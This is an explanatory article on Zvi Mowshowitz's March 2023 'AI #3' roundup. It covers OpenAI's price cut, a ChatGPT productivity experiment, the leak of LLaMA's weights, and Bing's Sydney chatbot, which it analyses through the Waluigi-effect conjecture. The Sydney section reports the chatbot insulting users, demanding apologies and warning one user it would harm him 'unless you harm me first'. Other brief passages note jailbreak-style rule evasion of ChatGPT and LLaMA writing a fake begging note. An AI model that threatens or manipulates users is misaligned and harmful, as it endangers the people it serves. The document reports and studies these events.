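# Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #3" (March 2023): the LLaMA leak, Bing's Sydney and the dispute over AI risk

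## What was AI #3, and what AI news did it report?

*AI #3* is the third issue of a weekly roundup of AI news by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He published it on 9 March 2023 on his own blog and on LessWrong, a forum whose members had argued about the dangers of advanced AI for years before ChatGPT. The issue covered Meta's LLaMA model, whose files had leaked online; the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney; a steep price cut at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; and a long dispute over whether AI could kill everybody.

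GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, lists the post at 12:20 UTC that day, with a reading time of 62 minutes. Mowshowitz had begun the series sixteen days earlier, on 21 February, with *AI #1*, an attempt to clear a browser full of open tabs about Bing. *AI #2* followed at the start of March. He opened *AI #3* by announcing a four-day holiday in Mexico and joking that the pace of events would slow: "I mean, they have to. Don't they?" OpenAI announced GPT-4 five days later, on 14 March, according to Simon Willison's weblog (2023), and Mowshowitz gave the first five news sections of *AI #4* to it. By November 2026 the series had reached AI #195.

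Nearly all of this news concerned language models. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next piece of a text, and one that predicts well enough can write essays and hold a conversation. The pieces are called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge for their models by the token. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, which is why the leak of LLaMA's weights mattered. After this training alone, a model will continue any text, polite or vile. To turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. They hope RLHF will help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Mowshowitz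 did not think RLHF could solve that problem.

Mowshowitz divided the issue into 26 numbered sections. Sixteen deal with the state of AI that week, eight with what he called "not destroying all value in the universe", and the last is jokes. He gave LLaMA about two hundred words, including several puns on its name, and spent well over a thousand on a single reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 2%. His list of the week's top items included the LLaMA release, a Google paper on answering medical questions, and a quick fix by Microsoft to stop Sydney claiming to be conscious. He ranked the Waluigi effect first. This is the conjecture that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.

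### A tenth of the price

On 1 March OpenAI had begun selling access to ChatGPT's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets developers' software send text to the model and get text back. Until then, The Decoder (2023) reported, the model had been available only through OpenAI's website. The new model, gpt-3.5-turbo, cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, noted that this was a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003, previously the most powerful GPT-3 model. The price of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, therefore fell from $20 to $2. Mowshowitz estimated a week later that 33,000 tokens would hold about half of one of his posts. At that rate, the cost of feeding a model a whole post, in instalments, would have fallen from about $1.30 to 13 cents.

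The 90% figure refers to both a cut in OpenAI's costs and a cut in price. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI wrote that "system-wide optimizations" had reduced its costs for ChatGPT by 90% since December, and that it was passing the savings on. The price cut is measured against an older model that did similar work, because ChatGPT itself had never had a price per token.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had cut its price by 90% to scare off potential competitors, because a company with a very popular product would not make such a cut to maximise revenue. He would not have been surprised to learn that OpenAI, with Microsoft's funding, was losing money on every call, though he also assumed that real savings had made the cut possible.

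MarTech's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT API at very low prices* left both explanations open, a true fall in costs and a loss-leader to ward off competitors. Both could be true. OpenAI gave the fall in its costs only as a percentage, so an outsider could not tell whether it made a profit at $2 per million tokens. OpenAI did pass on the saving at once, when a seller with no close competitor could have kept some of it, and this favours Mowshowitz's reading. But the price cut did little to deter Google, the largest rival. By the next issue, Mowshowitz was reporting that Google would build generative AI into its office products.

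OpenAI also changed its terms for developers along with the price, and said it would not train on what they sent through the API, as Nel (2023) noted in *What OpenAI's API announcement means for makers*. Nathan Labenz, whose long threads on OpenAI's pricing Mowshowitz was answering, took this to mean that the company no longer needed the text. Mowshowitz thought Labenz had overlooked the text's value. He argued that a record of everything a start-up asks of a model would reveal its prompts, product and business plan, which OpenAI or Microsoft could then copy. He concluded that no firm with serious money at stake would accept that, so OpenAI had to promise not to look at the data or lose its most interesting customers to a competitor that did.

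This fitted his argument in *AI #2*, the week before, that a provider offering such a promise would gain "a strong competitive advantage" with customers. But in the same passage he gave reasons to think copying was harder than people feared, since someone reading a company's API calls does not see how it decides which calls to make or what it does with the answers. A hospital or law firm would also refuse to let OpenAI train on its text for confidentiality reasons, even if it had no fear of imitators. The commercial pressure he described is therefore credible, but fear of copying is only one of several customer worries that would have led OpenAI to make the same promise.

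He was more cautious about how cheap chat would affect equality. He wrote that access had already been nearly free, and that the effect would depend on jobs, earnings and what governments did with the technology.

Mowshowitz also cited press reports on Microsoft's Kosmos-1, a model that could take in images as well as text and reportedly solve visual puzzles and pass visual IQ tests. Within a week, GPT-4, which also accepts images, had overshadowed it. He cited an estimate that generative-AI start-ups were worth $48 billion, six times the figure for 2020, with OpenAI accounting for most of it. He thought a fake video of President Biden announcing a military draft was much better than the one of Senator Elizabeth Warren from the previous issue, though still plainly not Biden.

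### ChatGPT and professional writing

The issue had one good piece of evidence on earnings, a new experiment by two MIT economists. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 444 college-educated professionals online: marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human-resources staff and managers. Each did two writing jobs typical of their occupation, such as a press release, an analysis plan or a delicate email, that took 20 to 30 minutes each. Between the two jobs, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, got a short lesson in it and were told they could use it on the second. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had a similar chore. Three experienced people from the same occupation, who did not know which group the writer was in, marked each text from 1 to 7,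 and writers earned a bonus for good marks. The first job measured each person's ability before ChatGPT was introduced.

About 81% of the treated group chose to use ChatGPT. The treated group finished in 17 minutes on average, against 27 for the control group, and its average mark was 4.54, against 3.79. The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed. Both got faster, but only the weak writers' marks improved. The correlation between people's marks on the first and second jobs was 0.49 in the control group and 0.25 in the treated group, where 1 would mean the first mark perfectly predicted the second and 0 would mean it didn't predict it at all.

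The working paper is dated 10 March, a day after *AI #3*, so Mowshowitz read a slightly earlier draft. *Science* published the study that July, and Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023) reprinted the abstract. A later manuscript by Noy and Zhang has the same headline figures as that abstract but differs from the working paper in a few important places.

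| Measure | Working paper | Later manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 444 | 453 |
| Time saved | 37% | 40% |
| Gain in quality | 0.45 standard deviations | 0.45 standard deviations, or 18% |
| Correlation of first and second marks, control / treated | 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.41 / 0.14 |
| Treated people who reported handing in ChatGPT's text unedited | 68% | 33% |
| Used ChatGPT at work in the past week, after two weeks, treated / control | 33% / 18% | 34% / 18% |
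| The same after two months | no figure yet | 42% / 27% |

The share of people who submitted unedited ChatGPT output halved between versions of the paper, but the conclusion about editing did not change. Those who edited were active for only about three minutes after pasting in the text, and the time they spent editing was unrelated to their grades. Graders also rated ChatGPT's unedited output as highly as the edited text.

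Mowshowitz found the result about skill odd. He reasoned that if people were copying the question in and the answer out, their own ability should have almost entirely stopped mattering, yet it kept half its effect. He guessed that good writers were adding something by editing or by knowing what to ask for. The later figures leave less to explain, because the correlation fell by about two thirds and about a fifth of the treated group never used ChatGPT. If the marks of those non-users stayed as predictable as the control group's, they alone would account for roughly 0.08 of the remaining correlation of 0.14. Mowshowitz also noticed that people who declined the tool were slower and scored lower, and took this as a hint that humans who overrule the machine often make things worse. But these people chose to decline, so the comparison may only show what sort of person declines. The marks for unedited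 output are better evidence for his point.

His larger doubt was whether the tasks resembled real work. Users rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 in the experiment but about 3.65 in their own jobs. He also asked why only 33% of the treatment group were using it two weeks later. He suggested that perhaps ChatGPT is good at generic answers, the graders rewarded them, and much of a real job consists of something else.

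Noy and Zhang largely grant this. Their tasks called for clear, persuasive, fairly generic prose and didn't require exact facts or knowledge of a particular company, and the researchers expected somewhat smaller gains in the wider economy. But most participants called the tasks realistic and had done similar ones before. The low take-up is also weaker evidence than Mowshowitz suggested. Only about a third of non-users said ChatGPT was no use in their job. Another third did not know about it or had no account, and the rest either had employers who forbade it or found the service usually down during the day. Use rose in both groups over the next six weeks.

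Later work supports the doubt about fit. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), a review of experimental studies, concluded that gains depend on how well the tool suits the task and on the user's expertise and ability to judge the output, and that they vary considerably between industries and roles. The need to judge the output is in tension with Noy and Zhang's result, in which doing so added nothing. But they had set tasks in which a plausible text was a good text, and someone has to be able to spot the errors in tasks where an answer can be fluent but wrong.

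### Andreessen on unemployment

A tool that does in 17 minutes what used to take 27 may lead a firm to produce more, or to employ fewer people. Mowshowitz quoted at length a recent argument by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that AI could not reduce employment across the whole economy. The argument starts from a well-known chart of American prices, on which heavily regulated goods and services, such as hospital care and college tuition, keep getting more expensive while lightly regulated ones get cheaper. As the gap widens, the regulated sectors take up a growing share of spending. Suppose a household spends $50 a month on software and televisions and $50 on medicine and schooling. If technology halves the price of the first group and the household buys the same amount as before, the second group's share rises from 50% to 67%. Andreessen extended this trend until regulated sectors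 make up 99% of the economy. He argued that regulation keeps technology out of those sectors, so AI is in effect already illegal across most of the economy and cannot raise overall unemployment.

He also challenged critics to complain about either lost jobs in the cheap sectors or high prices in the expensive ones, but not both, because cutting prices in the expensive sectors means cutting jobs there.

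Mowshowitz called the effect large and important but the argument "too totalizing". The argument holds only if every productivity gain in the regulated sectors is either illegal or immediately absorbed, which he did not believe. Hospitals and colleges are expensive partly because they employ many people relative to their output, but there are other reasons too, so their prices could fall without layoffs. Greater efficiency could also increase output. If a country is committed to spending 18% of its income on health care and care becomes twice as efficient, patients get twice as much care for the same money.

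Andreessen's reasoning has another gap. Rules that keep AI out of hospitals protect existing hospital jobs, but they do not require hospitals to hire a copywriter who has lost her job to ChatGPT. A sector's growing share of spending creates jobs only if the money is spent on staff.

Mowshowitz still agreed with the conclusion, but for a simpler reason. People would pay for much more work if enough good workers were available at the right price, and a society that AI has made richer could afford to hire for these "jobs in waiting". Noy and Zhang thought the effect on employment would differ by trade. If programming became much cheaper, they wrote, demand might grow enough to employ more programmers, but demand for advertising may not grow as much. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy would be very different if the technology raised the wages of lower-paid workers than if it raised those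 of people already earning well.

The experiment measured ChatGPT's direct effect on individual workers, so it could not show how firms would hire afterwards. Noy and Zhang gave the example of advertising, where a firm might get the best results from one senior manager directing ChatGPT or from ten juniors writing prompts and editing the output.

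## How did LLaMA's weights get out, and what did the leak change?

LLaMA is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023 and designed to be cheap to run. Developers at the time followed a rule for dividing a fixed training budget between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The rule recommended about 20 tokens of text per weight. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, objected that it ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A company trains a model once but pays for computing every time somebody uses it, so it can make sense to train a small model for much longer than the rule advises. Meta trained its smallest model on a trillion tokens, about 150 per weight, and found that it was still improving.

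About 82% of the training text came from crawls of the public web. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia in 20 languages, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta used only data that anyone could obtain, so that it would be free to share the result. The 13-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both have scores. The largest LLaMA was about level with the best models at Google and DeepMind. It trailed them by a few points on a broad exam of academic subjects, and Touvron and colleagues suspected this was because they had used too few books.

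Anyone could download the code for running the models from GitHub, but Meta restricted access to the weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered them under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and said it would decide case by case, to "prevent misuse". Applicants filled in a Google form. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream*, numerous Reddit users said Meta approved them without asking much.

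### From 4chan to everyone

The weights reached the public within a week. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the earliest time, reporting that a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, at about 9:45 pm in India on Thursday 2 March. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* both date the leak to Friday 3 March. Probably the first link went up on Thursday and most people came across it on Friday. Time zones cannot explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning in the United States when llamanon posted.

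The accounts also differ on what the torrent contained. The Indian magazine mentions only the smallest and largest models, but a researcher who downloaded the files that weekend found all four sizes. More than one torrent was soon circulating, so the first may have been incomplete. Alternatively, the magazine may have named only the two ends of the range.

Somebody then filed a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files, on Meta's LLaMA page. The request was to add the torrent link beside the application form, to "save bandwidth".

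The researcher was Shawn Presser, who posts on GitHub as shawwn. He had earlier assembled Books3, a book collection in LLaMA's training data. According to an interview transcript he published (shawwn, 2023), the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. Presser downloaded the models in about half an hour and told everyone on Twitter. Meta shut the link off within two hours. Presser started work on a copy at around 2 am and within 90 minutes had put it on a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people used it.

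The stray link probably allowed Meta to identify the leaker, who Presser thought was an approved outsider, not an employee. Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that its release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta also sent GitHub a takedown request for a copy of the model. Meta said it would keep its open research practices, according to Guzman (2023) in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*.

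Mowshowitz thought it had been obvious from the start that LLaMA's weights would leak. In *AI #3* he wrote that releasing weights "for researchers" was code for "on Torrent within 24 hours". He was joking, and the leak actually took six or seven days, but his point holds because a file given to hundreds of strangers is only as secure as the least careful of them. He worried that everybody now had a fairly good model that had never been through RLHF, "so you can get it to do absolutely anything".

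That is right about refusals but less so about obedience. A model that only continues text may not answer a question. When one early user asked LLaMA about the meaning of life, it produced a rambling paragraph that included "I'm not really a party girl". Presser advised people to type an opening such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish. He also found that Meta's sample code chose words too randomly and did nothing to discourage repetition. With those settings fixed, he judged the largest model close to GPT-3.

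### Why a laptop was enough

Running a language model normally means holding all its weights in memory, so the memory needed is roughly the number of weights times the size of each. Meta stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. The smallest LLaMA therefore needs 6.7 billion × 2 bytes, or 13.4 gigabytes (GB), and the largest needs 130.4 GB. Presser's download was 235.2 billion bytes, close to the 234.8 billion expected from storing the four models' 117.4 billion weights at two bytes each.

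Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its weights so they can be stored in fewer bits. Rounding from 16 bits to four is coarse, since four bits can distinguish only 16 values instead of 65,536, but the model usually still works and takes up a quarter of the space.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
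| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 26.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.0 GB | 16.3 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 130.4 GB | 32.6 GB |

The largest model is too big at 16 bits per weight for a single A100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, but it fits at eight. By 5 March one user was running it that way on a rented chip for $1.50 an hour. The smallest model fits on an ordinary laptop at four bits.

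Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, soon made that practical with llama.cpp, a rewrite of Meta's code in C and C++ that could quantise the weights to four bits. Willison (2023), in *March 2023*, recorded running the 7B model on his MacBook on 11 March. It took up 4 GB, slightly more than the table gives because the file also stores scaling factors for the rounded weights. He also recorded that Artem Andreenko had it working a day later on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory. It took about ten seconds per token there, so a hundred-word answer would have taken over 20 minutes.

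On 13 March researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, which they had made by training the 7B LLaMA model further on 52,000 examples of following instructions, for less than $600. They reported that it behaved much like text-davinci-003, the GPT-3 model whose price OpenAI had just undercut. A week earlier, Presser had predicted that a personal ChatGPT was a year or two away because somebody would first have to work out how to apply RLHF. Alpaca got much of the way there with a few hundred dollars of ordinary training on examples. It also removed the main limit on Mowshowitz's "absolutely anything", because a model can be trained to follow instructions without being trained to refuse any.

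Hobbyists could work with LLaMA cheaply only because the leak spared them the cost of training it. Training the largest version took 2,048 A100s about 21 days, or roughly a million chip-hours, which no hobbyist could have paid for.

### For and against open weights

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, responded to the leak by telling people to prepare for loads of personalised spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). gHacks' *Brace for impact* carried his tweet, in which he called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in remarks quoted by CyberScoop that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each widely distributed one was another chance for somebody to find a dangerous ability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had produced the worst possible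 arrangement, because LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who went looking for it.

Presser thought the benefits would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one. He argued that individuals should be able to experiment with the tools that professional researchers have, and that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. He remembered similar alarm over GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019, which did no wide-scale harm after its release. Meta argued that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding why language models work, and so from fixing their bias and falsehoods. Open weights also prevent a few companies from deciding alone who may use the technology and for what.

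The most careful reply to Ladish was *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They noted that slightly weaker open models had been available for years, and that apart from a research study they knew of no documented case of anyone using one maliciously. Students cheated and websites published machine-written rubbish, but they did so to save time or make money, and they could use ChatGPT for that. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the cost of writing held spammers back. Scammers have to find the few people who will fall for the scam, and some make their messages deliberately unconvincing so that only the most gullible reply. Narayanan and Kapoor took no position on whether companies should open their models, but proposed that people rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious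 use after a few months.

Mowshowitz's column weakens the case that LLaMA gave criminals something new. A few paragraphs after the LLaMA item, he described how almost any odd style of language got ChatGPT to ignore its rules, and called OpenAI's patching "a losing battle". A fraudster in March 2023 could therefore get what he wanted from ChatGPT without renting hardware to run LLaMA. But OpenAI could close an account or withdraw a model, and Meta could do neither once the torrent was out. Because releasing weights can't be undone, the argument over open weights depends on how dangerous the model is and how much more dangerous its successors will be. Presser accepted this. Asked whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, he said no, "but we're not there yet", and thought that point might come within ten years.

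### Forecasts about fraud

Mowshowitz disliked the release but did not share Ladish's fear of scams. He expected defences to keep pace with AI-assisted fraud far better than most people thought. Software built on the same models could flag suspicious messages, and families could agree on a secret phrase to prove that a caller was genuine. He discussed a press report that about 36,000 Americans a year, roughly one in 10,000, fell for callers who impersonated someone they knew. He thought that even ten times as many would be "mostly fine", though he expected things to get worse for the elderly. He objected to the leak because, if LLaMA helped people build more language models, it would raise the chance of losing everything.

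Fraud losses reported to the US Federal Trade Commission rose 42%, from $8.8 billion in 2022 to $12.5 billion in 2024. The number of fraud reports grew much less, from 2.4 million to 2.6 million, but the share involving a loss rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. These figures seem to count against the forecast that defences would hold. They don't look much like Ladish's flood either, though many people who receive spam never report it.

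None of this can be traced to LLaMA. The Commission records how a scammer made contact and how the victim paid, but its totals do not show whether a language model wrote the message, or which one. Investment scams made up the largest share of the 2024 losses, at $5.7 billion, and fraudsters ran those before ChatGPT existed. Defences may also have improved, but not enough to stop losses from rising.

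Two U.S. senators gave an early, unintended answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's test. On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They had every reason to list the harm LLaMA had done, but their examples were people using it to write Tinder profiles and conversations, and Stanford taking down its Alpaca demonstration because of false and troubling answers. Their examples of actual crime involved other systems, with pornographic deepfakes made using the image generator Stable Diffusion, and malware and phishing written with ChatGPT. They found it "easy to imagine" spammers adopting LLaMA, but three months after the leak they cited no case.

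The senators made a stronger case about Meta's conduct. They granted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few large firms from dominating the field. But they argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, and that it had published far less about risks and safeguards than OpenAI had for GPT-4. When asked to write a note from a son begging for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The senators gave Zuckerberg nine days to explain what risk assessment Meta had done and whether it had considered offering researchers access through an API instead.

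### Open weights since the leak

Meta kept releasing model weights after the leak. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially, so the approval process that llamanon had defeated no longer mattered much. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 that July. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) still counts Meta among the developers of open-weight models, but his timeline of important models has no Meta entry between Llama 3.1 and August 2026. Of the ten models he lists from January 2025 to August 2026, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. His list is selective and omits Llama 4, whose weights Meta released in April 2025, but it shows how far the lead has moved to Chinese developers.

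A week before *AI #3*, Mowshowitz reported a forecast by the investor Elad Gil that cheap alternatives would trail the best closed models by about two generations. Gil's own wording in *AI Platforms, Markets, & Open Source* was softer. He wrote that open models "may end up a generation or two behind", perhaps one to two years, unless a large backer appeared. He reasoned that each new generation would cost far more to train, while the cost of copying the previous one would fall to a tenth.

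Two months later, a Google employee argued the reverse in a leaked memo that SemiAnalysis published as *Google We Have No Moat*. He wrote that open-source developers were already "lapping us" because people could run language models on a phone and customise one on a laptop in an evening.

By the end of 2026 the gap was shorter than Gil expected, but it had not closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many tests and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. It compares the difference in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is about half a generation, judging by the version numbers.

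The lag depends on what the tests measure. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably more accurate. For finding and exploiting software flaws, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these estimates are shorter than Gil's one to two years.

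His own exception partly explains this, since Meta and then several Chinese companies became the large backers he had in mind. He was less right about price. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's maker charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A lag of a few months gives defenders little time, and open-weight models are now far more capable than LLaMA was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI calls the misuse risk from such models "persistent and irreversible". AISI also sees benefits for honest users, who can keep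 their data private and rely on a model that no company can alter or switch off.

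## Why did Bing's chatbot turn hostile, and has the Waluigi explanation held up?

The chatbot that Microsoft launched three weeks before the LLaMA leak may also not have been trained with RLHF. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a version of its Bing search engine that could search the web, summarise what it found and hold a conversation. Within days, people from the waiting list were posting screenshots in which it argued with them, insulted them and made threats.

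In *Bing*, Willison (2023) collected several of these exchanges. One user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023, but replied that the film, due in December 2022, was not out yet. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it changed the year to 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It wrote, "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good chatbot," and ended by asking for an apology.

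According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), a 23-year-old German student named Marvin von Hagen got the chatbot to reveal its codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its rules. He tweeted the rules, then asked the chatbot what it honestly thought of him and whether its rules mattered more than not harming him. It searched the web, found his tweets and called him a potential threat. It said its rules came first but that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". Fortune (2023) reported that in a two-hour conversation with *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot went from cordial to mistrustful to declaring its love for him.

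The behaviour was hard to reproduce. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery (2023), failed when he copied other people's prompts and succeeded only when he asked about von Hagen.

Microsoft first tried to fix the problem by limiting conversations to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, because very long sessions could confuse the model, as the company explained in *The new Bing & Edge*. By 8 March, the day before *AI #3* came out, it had raised the limits to ten and 120, Digital Trends (2023) reported.

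### An unfinished GPT-4

Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several countries for a year without a complaint of this kind. But Semafor found that early testers had complained. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed the best-known technical explanation that February, in a comment on LessWrong. He argued that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that had never been through the RLHF used for ChatGPT. He reasoned that OpenAI would not have given Microsoft the human ratings it had spent years collecting, and that Microsoft had only a couple of months after ChatGPT's success to build something similar. Training the model on sample dialogues would have been much quicker. A model trained only to imitate dialogue will answer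 a normal question normally, but if a conversation goes wrong, the most likely continuation is more of the same. Sydney got stranger after a strange exchange, while ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner.

Willison (2023), in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, said this matched some of his suspicions. A few days earlier, he had guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions, one of which asked for "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" replies.

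Part of Gwern's guess soon proved right when Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Morris, 2023, *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*). *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing this model without more training, because reducing its inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which found that Microsoft had already tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board.

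The claim about RLHF is probable but unconfirmed. A December 2023 *New Yorker* article described hundreds of workers rating the answers of Microsoft's GPT-4, which is RLHF. Gwern replied that this probably happened after the scandal and that the article had blurred the order of events. His reading fits the behaviour and the reported warning better, but Microsoft has not published an account of the training that would settle the matter.

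### How a helpful character implies a hostile one

The lack of RLHF explains why the chatbot was unrestrained, but not why it became hostile rather than incoherent. Cleo Nardo, a LessWrong writer, offered an explanation on 3 March in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after Waluigi, the spiteful counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi.

Nardo began with simulator theory, the view that a language model imitates whatever characters and processes could have produced the text so far. The internet contains facts, jokes, lies and novels, and any of them could follow a bare question. Developers therefore put a description of an honest, helpful assistant before the question, because characters described that way give correct answers more often. But the description is also text, and the model may continue it as fiction. Nardo's example was Jane, who is described as having an IQ of 9,000. That description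 is typical of bad science fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to advance the plot, so this much praise makes Jane's answers worse.

Mowshowitz called Nardo's post "by far the best explanation" of Sydney's hostility that he had seen, and tried to condense it for a wider audience. Only 25% of the followers who answered his poll accepted its first premise, simulator theory, though he thought more would have done so if the question had not included the word "every". Some who voted no agreed that, for practical purposes, a model simulates whatever it needs to in order to predict the next words.

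The second premise is that describing a good character also makes its opposite easier to produce. Nardo gave three reasons. Rules tend to appear in text near violations of them, so a forum notice that bans talk of pink elephants suggests that somebody has been talking about them. Stories often pit a hero against a villain with the opposite traits. And defining a set of traits takes far more information than stating whether a character has them. If it takes 1,000 bits to specify politeness, honesty and the rest, one more bit meaning "reverse everything" gives the opposite character, which would take 1,001 bits to specify from scratch.

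This third reason depends on the other two, because a character can be easy to specify and still be unlikely to appear. The training text must also contain many characters who turn out to be the opposite of how they were described.

Nardo next assumed that a polite reply fits both a sincerely helpful character and a hostile one, since spies and con men are polite while it suits them. A threat fits only the hostile character, because a sincerely helpful one has little reason to threaten anybody. Nardo conjectured from this that the hostile character is a stable end state, which a model can fall into at any moment but cannot leave. The evidence was that in the collected Sydney chats the tone turned nasty and never recovered. This is weak evidence, because people had collected those chats for their nastiness. Commenters also pointed out that fiction has many gruff characters with good hearts.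 Nardo replied that these were probably too rare to matter.

### Would a polite chatbot always turn?

To see how large the asymmetry is, suppose Luigi and Waluigi are equally likely given the text so far. Luigi is always polite, while Waluigi is polite half the time and rude half the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each character's probability by the chance that it would have given the latest reply, then rescales the results to add up to one. After one polite reply, Luigi has 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and Waluigi has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Waluigi's probability falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. After *n* polite replies, it is 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

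| Polite replies so far | Probability of Waluigi | Chance that the next reply is rude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A single rude reply raises the probability of Waluigi to 100%, because Luigi is never rude. But the model may never give a rude reply, and each polite one makes rudeness less likely. The overall chance that the model is ever rude is 50%, the same as the probability of Waluigi at the start. A commenter raised this objection using the same numbers, and Nardo conceded that the maths was probably right.

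Other commenters defended the conjecture by noting that a model can take in only a limited stretch of text. If that stretch covers only the last ten replies, Waluigi's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so the chance of a rude reply never falls below 1 in 2,050. A long enough conversation will therefore turn rude, and if Waluigi then stays rude, it will never turn back. Nardo accepted the argument but still gave up the claim that the change was inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

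This defense does little to explain Sydney. At those odds, a chatbot that had stayed polite for ten replies would last about another 2,050 on average, but Microsoft reported trouble in chats of 15 or more questions. In the simple model, the risk of hostility also falls as a polite conversation goes on, whereas Bing's problems grew with length. Nardo replied that the surviving Waluigis might be perfectly polite until a particular phrase triggered them. That removes the conflict, but the theory then predicts little unless somebody knows the phrase.

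Parakhin's simpler explanation was that in long chats the model lost track of who had said what and continued the pattern of the conversation, so once an argument began, it kept arguing. His account fits simulator theory well and doesn't require an opposite character.

### What RLHF does to a simulator

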